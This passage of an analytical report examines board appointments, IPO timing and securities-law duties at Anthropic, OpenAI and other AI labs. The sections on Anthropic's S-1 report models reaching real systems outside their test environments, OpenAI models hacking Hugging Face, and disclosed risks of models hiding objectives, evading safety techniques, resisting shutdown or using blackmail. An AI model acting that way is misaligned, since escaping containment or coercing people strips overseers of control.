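| Narasimhan | April 2026 | 1 to 2 months before | Law firm at work, informal bank talks |
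| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo | March 2024 | 27 months before | None |
| Nakasone | June 2024 | 24 months before | None |
| Kolter | August 2024 | 22 months before | None |
| Ogunlesi | January 2025 | 17 months before | None |
| Vélez, Vince | July 2026 | 6 weeks after | Draft S-1 submitted |
| Christiano | September 2026 | 3 months after | Draft S-1 submitted |

The first firm sign that Anthropic was preparing to list came ten weeks before Liddell's appointment. Business Standard (2025) relayed a Financial Times report of early December that the company had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to begin work on an IPO and had held informal talks with large investment banks. This was good but inconclusive evidence, because Wilson Sonsini had reportedly advised Anthropic since 2022 and the company had not chosen any banks. One of the newspaper's sources thought Anthropic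 might be ready to list in 2026, while another thought that unlikely. A spokesperson said the company had not decided when or whether to go public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Wilson Sonsini as the company's counsel, which confirms the report's choice of law firm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader of those reports put the chance of a listing within a year at 60%. Applying Venugopal and Yerramilli's ratio of 1.6 for Liddell's arrival would raise the chance to 71%. But that ratio is too high here, because it comes from startups, many of which have no outside directors, while Anthropic already had two. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the chance only to 64%.

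Liddell's experience with General Motors makes his appointment somewhat stronger evidence of IPO preparation than it would otherwise be. But his later work on the board was not only financial, since he and Narasimhan make up its safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A director can sit on several committees, so this doesn't rule out a role in the IPO, but the February coverage gave little reason to expect the assignment.

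Outsiders could learn even less about a listing from Narasimhan's appointment. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic could go public as early as October at a valuation of up to $630 billion. That date was only about a month too early, and reporters had got it without help from the board. Outsiders could learn more about control from his appointment, because it gave the trust's appointees a board majority before the company submitted its draft.

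The appointment of two bank chiefs to OpenAI's board added little to what was already public about its plans to list. Reuters had reported in autumn 2025 that the company might file as early as the second half of 2026, and OpenAI disclosed in June that it had submitted a draft S-1. Anyone who learned of the appointments in July could already have known about the filing. Dina may be right that no earlier governance signal was clearer, but the filing was a much clearer sign that OpenAI was preparing to list.

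The two directors' appointments also did not indicate when OpenAI would list. Asianet Newsable wrote that the IPO could come later in 2026, while Dina cited a Bloomberg report that it could come as soon as 2027, and the appointments were equally consistent with both dates. They did give outsiders some new information about OpenAI's readiness to meet public-company rules, because Vince is well qualified to chair an audit committee. OpenAI had apparently chosen to have that chair in place well before it listed.

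At both labs, seasoned outsiders also joined the board too often for an appointment alone to identify the year before a listing. Anthropic added one in 2024, one in 2025 and two in 2026. OpenAI added at least one in each of those years, with most joining in 2024. Only the details can help, such as Anthropic's faster pace in 2026 or the choice of a former finance chief, and they are weaker evidence than a count of famous names might suggest. Ogunlesi, for example, had as strong a background in finance as Vince, but he arrived 17 months before the filing.

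Press coverage of the directors seems to have depended more on IPO news than on their experience. Hastings had run a listed company for two decades, but in May 2025 the Los Angeles Times presented him as a technology executive and philanthropist. Narasimhan had held no directorship at another company, according to Swissinfo, yet reporters connected him with an IPO because by April 2026 many people expected one. This coverage shouldn't count as separate evidence, because it partly repeats the earlier reports about lawyers and banks.

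The public learned of two of the more telling signs only from Anthropic's S-1 in October, when the listing was no longer in doubt. In February 2026, a week after Liddell joined, Anthropic granted its finance chief, Krishna Rao, 1.86 million share units that depended partly on the IPO registration taking effect, according to Financial Express. Private companies often attach such conditions so that employees don't owe tax on shares they cannot sell, so the grant was not proof of a plan. In September, Anthropic adopted its first formal pay policy for outside directors, of a kind that suits a listed company. The policy gives them $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares a year and takes effect the day before the registration does.

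Rao's appointment as finance chief in April 2024 was a visible but early sign of the listing. It came about two and a half years beforehand, which is close to the average in the Stanford survey. He had not been finance chief of a listed company, but he had worked in finance and corporate development at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021, a period that included its IPO.

Two companies are far too few to estimate how often an appointment leads to a listing, and one of them hasn't listed yet. They also aren't independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the two labs compete for the same customers and investors, and each has a reason to match the other's preparations. The two cases can show that a particular inference would have failed, as with Ogunlesi or Simo, but not how often such inferences fail.

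### Other AI developers

xAI reached public investors as part of SpaceX, so it never needed a board of its own that met an exchange's requirements. Any signs of a coming listing would have appeared on SpaceX's board instead. For years that board consisted mainly of Elon Musk, the company's president Gwynne Shotwell, and long-standing investors such as Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek. Musk also controlled the company, with more than three quarters of the votes according to a 2021 filing with the US telecommunications regulator.

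Musk kept that control after the listing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, describes SpaceX's IPO as concentrating power with Musk and contrasts it with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven co-founders. An outside director who opposes Musk can lose the seat, so having a distinguished director is little evidence that the company would keep a safety commitment he no longer wanted.

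Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, months before any of the American companies. The Hong Kong exchange requires every listed company to have at least three independent non-executive directors, who must make up at least a third of the board, and one of them must have accounting or financial expertise. A company preparing to list there will therefore almost certainly appoint such directors, whether or not it values their advice, so their appointment does almost nothing to distinguish it from others on the exchange.

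Zhipu had given a clearer and earlier sign that it intended to go public. In April 2025 it registered with the Beijing office of China's securities regulator for "tutoring", the period in which an investment bank prepares a company to list on a mainland exchange. Its shares began trading nine months later, though in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

In September 2025 Roger Dassen, the finance chief of the listed Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, joined the strategic committee that advises the French lab Mistral. The seat came with ASML's €1.3 billion investment, which made it Mistral's largest shareholder, so Dassen was an investor's representative rather than an outside director. A company might want someone with his background before an IPO, but his appointment is weaker evidence that Mistral hoped to list than what its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2025, which was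 that an IPO was the plan.

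## What does the timing of a listing say about a lab's readiness?

Anthropic listed in November 2026, and OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. This order is weak evidence that Anthropic was better prepared, because readiness only sets the earliest date on which a company can list. After that, the company may go ahead because it needs money, because investors are paying high prices, or because a rival is about to list. These other reasons explain a good deal of the timing at both labs.

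### What research shows about timing

*Why Do Companies Go Public?* (Pagano, Panetta and Zingales, 1998) compared about 70 Italian companies that listed between 1982 and 1992 with a much larger group that stayed private. Large companies were more likely to list, and so were companies in industries where listed shares were expensive relative to book value. When that ratio was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a listing were about a quarter higher. After listing, the companies invested less and reduced their debts, which suggests that their owners were taking advantage of high share prices rather than raising money for good projects.

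Lowry (2003), in *Why Does IPO Volume Fluctuate So Much?*, found a bigger role for the need for money than the Italian study did. Companies' demand for capital and investors' optimism both had large effects on the number of US IPOs from 1960 to 1996, while the difficulty of judging a company from outside had only a small effect. The two studies are compatible, since Lowry explains why the number of listings varies from year to year and the Italian study explains which companies list.

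Brau and Fawcett (2006), in *Initial Public Offerings*, surveyed 336 chief financial officers and found that they also based the timing of an IPO mainly on overall market conditions. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied US companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and found that they were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq fell in the two months after they filed.

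In Chemmanur and He's model (*IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, 2011), a listed company can take market share from private competitors, so even a company with plenty of cash may list because it expects a competitor to. The model predicts that companies that list early in a wave of IPOs are more productive than those that list later, and US data supported this. If the pattern holds for AI labs, listing early is a sign of a strong business.

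None of these studies measured whether a company had reliable accounts or a working audit committee when it listed, or whether it could keep a promise that cost its shareholders money. Most of the companies were small and had few ways to raise large sums without listing. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March 2026, more than any IPO has raised, so the usual link between needing money and listing is probably weaker for the labs.

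### Anthropic's path to the market

Anthropic listed just under a year after the first reports that it had hired IPO lawyers. When the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired Wilson Sonsini, a company spokesperson said that companies of its size commonly operate as if they were already public, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. If that was true of Anthropic, it had much of the first kind of readiness well before it chose a date, though any large private company could make the same claim.

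Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June 2026, when its business looked unusually strong. A week earlier it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It was also partway through the quarter in which it made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, as CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* later reported. It had less immediate need for cash than most companies do when they file. Anthropic said only that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors.

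The expected date of Anthropic's listing then slipped. In August, a September listing seemed possible. Investors later expected one in October, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to The Business Times' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say*. By the time Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, the reported target was the week of 16 November. The company had told investors that revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Some investors cut their valuation to about $1.5 trillion.

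Paperwork may have caused part of the delay. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compared the first confidential draft with later versions and found that Anthropic had amended it five times before publishing. The table of contractual obligations had no figures in any version, including the public S-1, though its categories changed. The company may have been slow to compile the figures, or SEC staff may have questioned how it classified them. The SEC's letters should settle this, but they can't come out until about mid-December at the earliest.

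The public S-1 also had blanks where investors expected third-quarter results. Anthropic had probably not finished its quarterly accounts, according to National Law Review, though some readers suspected that it was hiding bad news. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), also doubted that the company could have prepared full results to the required standard in 26 days. Anthropic filled in the results and the obligations table on 2 November. It could not have waited much longer, because its June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November.

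That filing is some of the better evidence that Anthropic can meet public-company rules. It came 33 days after the quarter ended, within the 40 days a large listed company has to file its quarterly accounts. But one quarter is a short record, and filing quickly doesn't show that the figures are right. The earlier blanks don't show a "material weakness" either, the formal term for a flaw in financial controls that could let a significant error through, because a company can be late with a number and still get it right.

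Three days later, on 5 November, companies on the Nasdaq lost about $2.5 trillion in market value, and investors began to doubt that Anthropic would list that month. *Is Anthropic's mega IPO at risk over its $1.5 trillion valuation?* (Singh, 2026) reports that one investor thought the valuation might have to fall to nearly $1 trillion, another suggested raising about $80 billion instead of up to $100 billion, and a third raised the possibility of a delay. *Is Anthropic About To Delay The Biggest IPO Ever?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the chance of a listing by the end of November fell from 84% to 58% on the prediction market Polymarket.

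After the market fell, traders cut the odds of a November listing by 26 percentage points, although Anthropic's accounts, board and safety policies had not changed. They did so because they thought the date depended heavily on the market. If Anthropic had postponed, the delay would have given almost no evidence about its readiness.

Anthropic didn't postpone its listing. The roadshow began on 10 November and the shares started trading on the 19th, within the week it had reportedly been aiming for. This counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic was waiting for the best possible market. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Matt Kennedy of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital said in October that the company might get a higher valuation by waiting a year, but that no company wants to spend long on the verge of going public because it is a distraction.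 Still, the market was less hostile than the headlines suggested. Investors ordered many times more shares than were on offer, so Anthropic's bankers may simply have told it that the shares would sell.

### Complaints from the bankers

Bankers and lawyers who worked on Anthropic's offering complained about it afterwards. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a compressed timetable, last-minute changes, late financial projections and rushed document approvals. The night before the roadshow, a law firm sent the banks a document about selling shares in Canada, then told them to ignore it because it had the wrong price range and share information. The banks received the correct version of the main filing at about 2 a.m. New York time and had a few hours to approve it.

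Anthropic told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four people on the deal. It shared documents through a platform that recorded who read each page and didn't let bankers save copies. Reuters had published details of the draft S-1 nearly four weeks before the company made it public, so Anthropic had good reason to worry about leaks.

These complaints are weak evidence about the company's financial controls. They come from unnamed people who disliked the restrictions, and bankers had made similar complaints about SpaceX's IPO. Much of the friction came from secrecy, which a well-run company might also insist on. The late projections are stronger evidence, because investors' advisers need them and a well-prepared finance team should have them ready. But Anthropic may have held them back for fear of leaks. Jay Ritter, who researches IPOs at the University of Florida, attributed the unusual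 terms to the companies' market power. A smaller company would have had to give its banks more time and information.

The overnight approvals suggest that Anthropic was working to a date. A company that listed only when everything was ready would have little reason to ask 22 banks to check a filing overnight. The accounts could be used for about another three months, so Anthropic could have delayed briefly without starting again. It kept to its timetable instead, perhaps because it feared another market fall or wanted to list before Thanksgiving.

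One of Anthropic's demands points to competition with other labs. It asked some senior bankers to sign documents that would keep core members of the deal team from working with rivals, including OpenAI, for six months after the listing. That period runs until about 19 May 2027, which covers most of the half-year in which OpenAI reportedly hopes to list. At least one banker refused to sign. Anthropic may mainly have wanted to protect confidential information, but bankers told Reuters that such broad restrictions on individuals are rare.

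### Why OpenAI waited

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that an IPO was not in the company's near-term plans. Seven months later, on 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced its draft S-1, a week after Anthropic announced its own. A draft S-1 takes months to prepare, so OpenAI must have started before Anthropic's announcement. At most, that announcement affected when OpenAI submitted or disclosed its draft, although the timing made the two companies look as if they were racing.

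OpenAI did not name the plans that it thought would be easier to carry out as a private company. Like Stripe, it arranged a tender offer for employees at the current valuation, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that a listing could still come as early as the autumn.

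By August, Friar had told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility. She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic went first, because "We are running our own race."

On that account, OpenAI waited because it was free to, but other facts suggest it had less choice. Anthropic had just overtaken it on quarterly revenue, OpenAI's losses had widened sharply, and several of its executives had left. OpenAI had also signalled earlier that it might wait for a higher price. A company with disappointing results has a reason to stay private until they improve, whatever the state of its accounting systems or board.

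A different explanation appeared at the end of September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with the listing because of growing safety risks. That can't be the original reason for the delay, since Friar had told staff about 2027 about six weeks earlier. The company did not give up on listing either. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027, and answered yes when asked whether it could go public that year.

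Safety concerns may still have made the delay more attractive. In the same week as the Los Angeles Times report, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety tests. Holding back the model cost OpenAI more than postponing an IPO it had already moved to the following year, so it is better evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety.

OpenAI's private fundraising suggests that it wanted more cash than Friar's remarks implied. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company sought about $30 billion in the autumn and tried to close the round before Anthropic listed, partly to strengthen its finances in case its own IPO slipped again. In early November, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had secured only $11 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. Competition with Anthropic therefore seems to have hurried OpenAI's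 private round but not its IPO.

In his early December memo on revenue and discipline, Brockman in effect asked staff to think as if they already worked for a public company. This is a normal way to build the first kind of readiness. It may make the second kind harder to build, because employees who learn to judge decisions by their effect on revenue may be slower to recommend delaying a profitable model.

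### Cash for computing, or better governance?

Many people took Anthropic's large computing commitments as the reason for its IPO. These commitments totalled $895.4 billion on 30 September. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Another $150 billion to $175 billion may follow under contracts without fixed amounts.

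Anthropic was not short of money, however. Mowshowitz quotes its S-1 as showing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. The cash and investments total $131.7 billion, nearly twice the commitments due in the first year. If quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $16.96 billion, Anthropic would take in another $68 billion over a year, though it must also pay its staff and other costs out of that.

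Anthropic's commitments are larger after the first year, averaging about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its June savings and the roughly $79.4 billion due to it from the IPO add up to $211 billion, less than half of what it has to pay by then. The rest has to come from revenue or further fundraising. So Anthropic had enough cash to wait a year before listing, but it probably couldn't have avoided raising a great deal of money before 2030. Being listed makes that easier because it can sell more shares on the exchange.

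Anthropic's listing before OpenAI fits Chemmanur and He's account, in which the stronger business lists early and weaker ones follow, better than it fits an explanation based on immediate need for money. Need might well have put OpenAI first, since it had wider losses and was struggling to complete a private round, while Anthropic had recently made an operating profit. Two companies can't confirm a theory, and Anthropic had slipped back to a small operating loss by the time it listed. But its business results explain why it went first without assuming that it had better governance.

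The contents of the S-1 are more informative about governance than its date. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and put it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Because the pause risked these losses, it is a stronger signal than a promise. But Anthropic made that decision as a private company, without a daily share price that could fall in response.

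In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems outside their test environments, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. The public hadn't known this. OpenAI has not yet published an S-1, so outsiders know less about any similar failures there, and comparing the two labs on their disclosures would penalise Anthropic for publishing first. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Each lab has therefore accepted at least one costly delay for security or safety, and their listing order doesn't show which would do so again under pressure from shareholders.

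## What new duties does a lab take on when it lists?

A lab that lists in the US must publish accounts every quarter and have independent directors oversee its auditor. Shareholders can sue the lab and its directors if its prospectus is misleading. No SEC or exchange rule requires a lab to make its models safe. The rules cover safety only when it matters to investors, for example when a failed test delays a product they were counting on, and the company usually decides for itself whether a safety problem matters to them.

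The SEC does not vouch for what a company tells investors. According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate. If a company misleads investors, the SEC can take enforcement action later, and shareholders who lose money can sue.

### Who must sit on the board

Nasdaq requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent. Under its Rule 5605, the board decides whether a director has any relationship that would interfere with independent judgement, but some relationships disqualify a person automatically. A director is not independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years, received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period for anything other than board service, or are a close relative of one of its executives. The same applies if they are an executive of a business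 that pays the company, or is paid by it, more than 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue or $200,000, whichever is higher.

For a large lab, 5% of revenue is a lot of money. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from its filings reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The drug company Novartis could therefore spend $1.6 billion on Claude this year without automatically disqualifying its chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, as an independent director. Owning shares doesn't disqualify anyone, so even an investor's representative can be an "independent director" on Nasdaq. The tests mainly cover ties to management, and passing them is little indication of whether a director would vote to delay a profitable model.

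Independent directors must also control executive pay and nominations to the board, usually through two committees. The strictest rules apply to a third, the audit committee, which needs at least three members. Securities Lawyer 101's *Nasdaq Director Independence Standards Rule 5605* (2026) explains that a director can be independent enough for the board and still not qualify for this committee. Its members must also meet the SEC's Rule 10A-3, which bars them from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company or being affiliated with it. All members must be able to read financial statements, and at least one must have financial expertise.

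The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. According to Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019), it must also have money for its own lawyers and advisers, and a procedure for handling complaints about accounting, financial controls and auditing, including confidential complaints from employees. A lab employee could use this procedure to report inflated revenue. The rule doesn't require a similar channel for reporting that a model is dangerous.

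A newly listed company has up to a year to meet these requirements. Nasdaq (2024) proposed the current timetable partly because audit committees needed three members from the start, but not all of them had to be independent yet, and companies were filling the remaining seats with non-independent directors.

| | At listing | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | One member, independent | Two members, most of them independent | Three members, all independent |
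| Pay and nominations committees | One independent member | Most members independent | All members independent |
| Whole board | No minimum | No minimum | Most directors independent |

A company has up to five business days after listing, or until its IPO closes if that is sooner, to seat the first independent member on each of its pay and nominations committees. The SEC agreed to this because companies often add directors between the first day of trading and the closing. Under the rule text the SEC published, a company that reaches an independent majority early and then loses it isn't in breach before its one-year deadline. For Anthropic, the 90-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027 and the one-year deadline in November 2027. OpenAI needs only one qualified audit committee member on the day it lists, so it has done more than the rules require so far by recruiting a chair for that committee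 many months ahead.

Some companies can skip much of this permanently. Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Navigating Corporate Governance for Nasdaq and NYSE Companies*, a controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It must disclose that it is using the exemption. Anthropic counts as controlled because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. OpenAI would probably qualify too, since its foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors.

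A controlled company must still follow the audit committee rules. These come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act required the SEC to keep companies without an independent audit committee off the exchanges. The SEC's rule has no general exception for controlled companies, so Nasdaq can't offer one. A founder with most of the votes may be entitled to choose the directors and set executive pay, but outside shareholders still need someone other than the founder's staff to check the accounts.

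### Accounts, reports and votes

Sarbanes-Oxley also makes executives personally responsible for the accounts. In every annual and quarterly report, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's procedures for gathering the information it must disclose. An executive who wilfully certifies a report that breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

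A listed company's management must assess in each annual report whether its financial controls work, and a large company's auditor must also give an opinion on them. Newly listed companies are exempt from both requirements until their second annual report. Smaller newcomers, known as emerging growth companies, can go without the auditor's opinion for up to five years, but Anthropic is too big to qualify. Investors should get the first auditor's opinion on its controls in early 2028. Until then, they can judge the controls only by its audited annual accounts and whether it files on time.

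A listed company must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with audited accounts, risk factors, lawsuits and management's account of the business. Anthropic's first is due by 31 March 2027. After each of the first three quarters, the company files a shorter, unaudited report on Form 10-Q. It must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as a director's departure, a change of auditor or a cyberattack that it considers material. In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The list of events doesn't include failed safety tests or AI incidents as such.

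Companies have had to report quarterly since 1970, but this may become optional. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them report every six months on a new Form 10-S, while leaving Form 8-K as it is. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026) explains that Form 10-S would require the same kinds of information as Form 10-Q. A company would choose once a year by ticking a box, and Nasdaq would have to change its own rule requiring quarterly figures, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). In August the SEC was still reviewing the more than 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026).

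Supporters say that fewer reports would let managers think further ahead, which might let a lab delay a model without having to explain a weak quarter. The effect would probably be small. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting quarterly, because investors expect it and loan agreements often require it. Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, but many companies there still publish quarterly figures.

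Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", also forbids a listed company to give material information to investors or analysts before it tells the public. If an executive accidentally reveals such information, the company must publish it within about a day. A lab can still share test results with a government institute or an outside evaluator, since the rule covers only people likely to trade or to advise those who do. But it could not privately tell its largest shareholder that its next model had failed a test unless the shareholder agreed to keep the news confidential.

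Public shareholders also elect directors, though at Anthropic the trust chooses a majority of the board, and they hold advisory votes on executive pay. They can put proposals to the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on safety testing. Under thresholds the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder needs to have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or less stock for longer, to submit one. At the IPO price, $25,000 is about 300 Anthropic shares, so someone who bought that many in November 2026 could submit a proposal from November 2027. Proposals are normally advisory even when they pass, and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on them. During the 2025–26 season, SEC staff also stopped ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals, which left companies freer to exclude them and fight any resulting lawsuit.

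### What directors risk

Directors of private companies can be sued for fraud or disloyalty. An IPO also exposes them to liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or is misleading because it omits a material fact, people who bought the shares can sue the company, its underwriters, its auditor and every director at the time. The buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, or usually that they read the document.

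A buyer who sues under Section 11 can recover at most the difference between the offer price and what the shares are worth when the suit begins, or what they fetched if the buyer sold them earlier. If Anthropic's shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 because of something its S-1 had concealed, each of the 980 million shares sold in the IPO would carry a claim of $23, or about $22.5 billion in all. Somebody who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading could also claim only $23 a share. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) describes a private placement of another $26 billion of stock. Those investors could not use Section 11 for the shares they bought there, because it covers only registered shares. Later buyers must prove that their shares came from the IPO, which becomes hard once employees and early investors start selling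 theirs.

If investors sue over a false statement in the S-1, the company has almost no defence beyond showing that something else caused their loss. A director can also escape liability by proving "due diligence", which means having made a reasonable investigation and had good reason to believe the statements were true. For parts that an expert has certified, such as the audited accounts, the director need only have had no reason to doubt them. No profession plays the auditor's role for AI safety, so a bank chief who joins a lab's board can rely on the auditor for the revenue figures but has to look into claims about the models' behaviour, or find people who can. An outside evaluator could in principle agree to be named as an expert in the S-1, but would then share the liability.

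In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York wrote that Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a director liable "no matter how new he is". It held a banker liable for errors in a bowling-alley builder's prospectus, although he had joined the board only about a month before the prospectus took effect and had relied on assurances from the company's officers.

Directors may have to answer for a company's registration statement, so joining a board shortly before an IPO is riskier than joining an ordinary private board. The risk is much greater at a company with something to hide, which makes joining a better signal in Spence's sense. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined OpenAI's board six weeks after it submitted its draft registration statement, so they presumably knew they might soon have to answer for it.

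Outside directors who are sued rarely pay anything themselves. Companies buy insurance for them, and since 1995 an outside director who didn't knowingly break the law has generally owed damages only in proportion to his or her share of the fault. Black, Cheffins and Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets. The best known involved Enron and WorldCom, whose directors paid about $13 million and $25 million. A wealthy director would probably mind the hours, the testimony and the damage to reputation more than the money.

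A director who leaves before the registration takes effect can also avoid Section 11 liability by following the legally required steps. A director who joins two years before the listing, as Jay Kreps did at Anthropic, has therefore not yet accepted that risk. Outsiders may learn more from a director's decision to stay through the IPO than from the decision to join the board.

After the IPO, shareholders who think a company has misled them usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud. They have to show that the company or its executives misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the rule, even about something the company should have disclosed, though a half-truth can. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had found a privacy flaw in its Google+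 network and then filed quarterly reports saying its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet settled for $350 million. A lab could face the same complaint if it kept warning that its models "could" escape a test environment after one already had.

Delaware law adds a duty to monitor the company's most important risks. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular reports on it and no set time to discuss it. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system to monitor such a risk. They also breach the duty if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings.

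Blue Bell was not a listed company, so the labs' directors already owe this duty. Listing adds many more shareholders who might sue and gives them more published material to support a case. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner and settled it for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

Model safety looks at least as central to a frontier lab as food safety was to Blue Bell, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have board committees for it. A Marchand claim is much harder to win when such a committee meets and keeps minutes, even if the committee makes bad decisions. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failures that broke no law. In 2022 one court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, partly for that reason. Safety laws therefore strengthen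 such claims. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### How Anthropic's S-1 describes safety

Under these rules, Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to risk factors, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

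Anthropic lists its reliance on its own models as a risk in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the next model. Anthropic adds that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also says that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it, and that flaws one model passes to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

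Anthropic says in its filing that safety could cost it money in several ways. Pausing training puts revenue at risk, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that they will be right. A serious accident at another lab could also hurt Anthropic by turning the public against AI and bringing in sweeping regulation.

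Rijo reports that Anthropic added a further warning to its filing on 2 November, a week after the first public version, saying it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, and meeting it could trigger extra rules. Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stands on the day it takes effect, so a company has good reason to keep adding such news until then.

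Investors also had to consider two disputes with the government. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned in the S-1 that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome.

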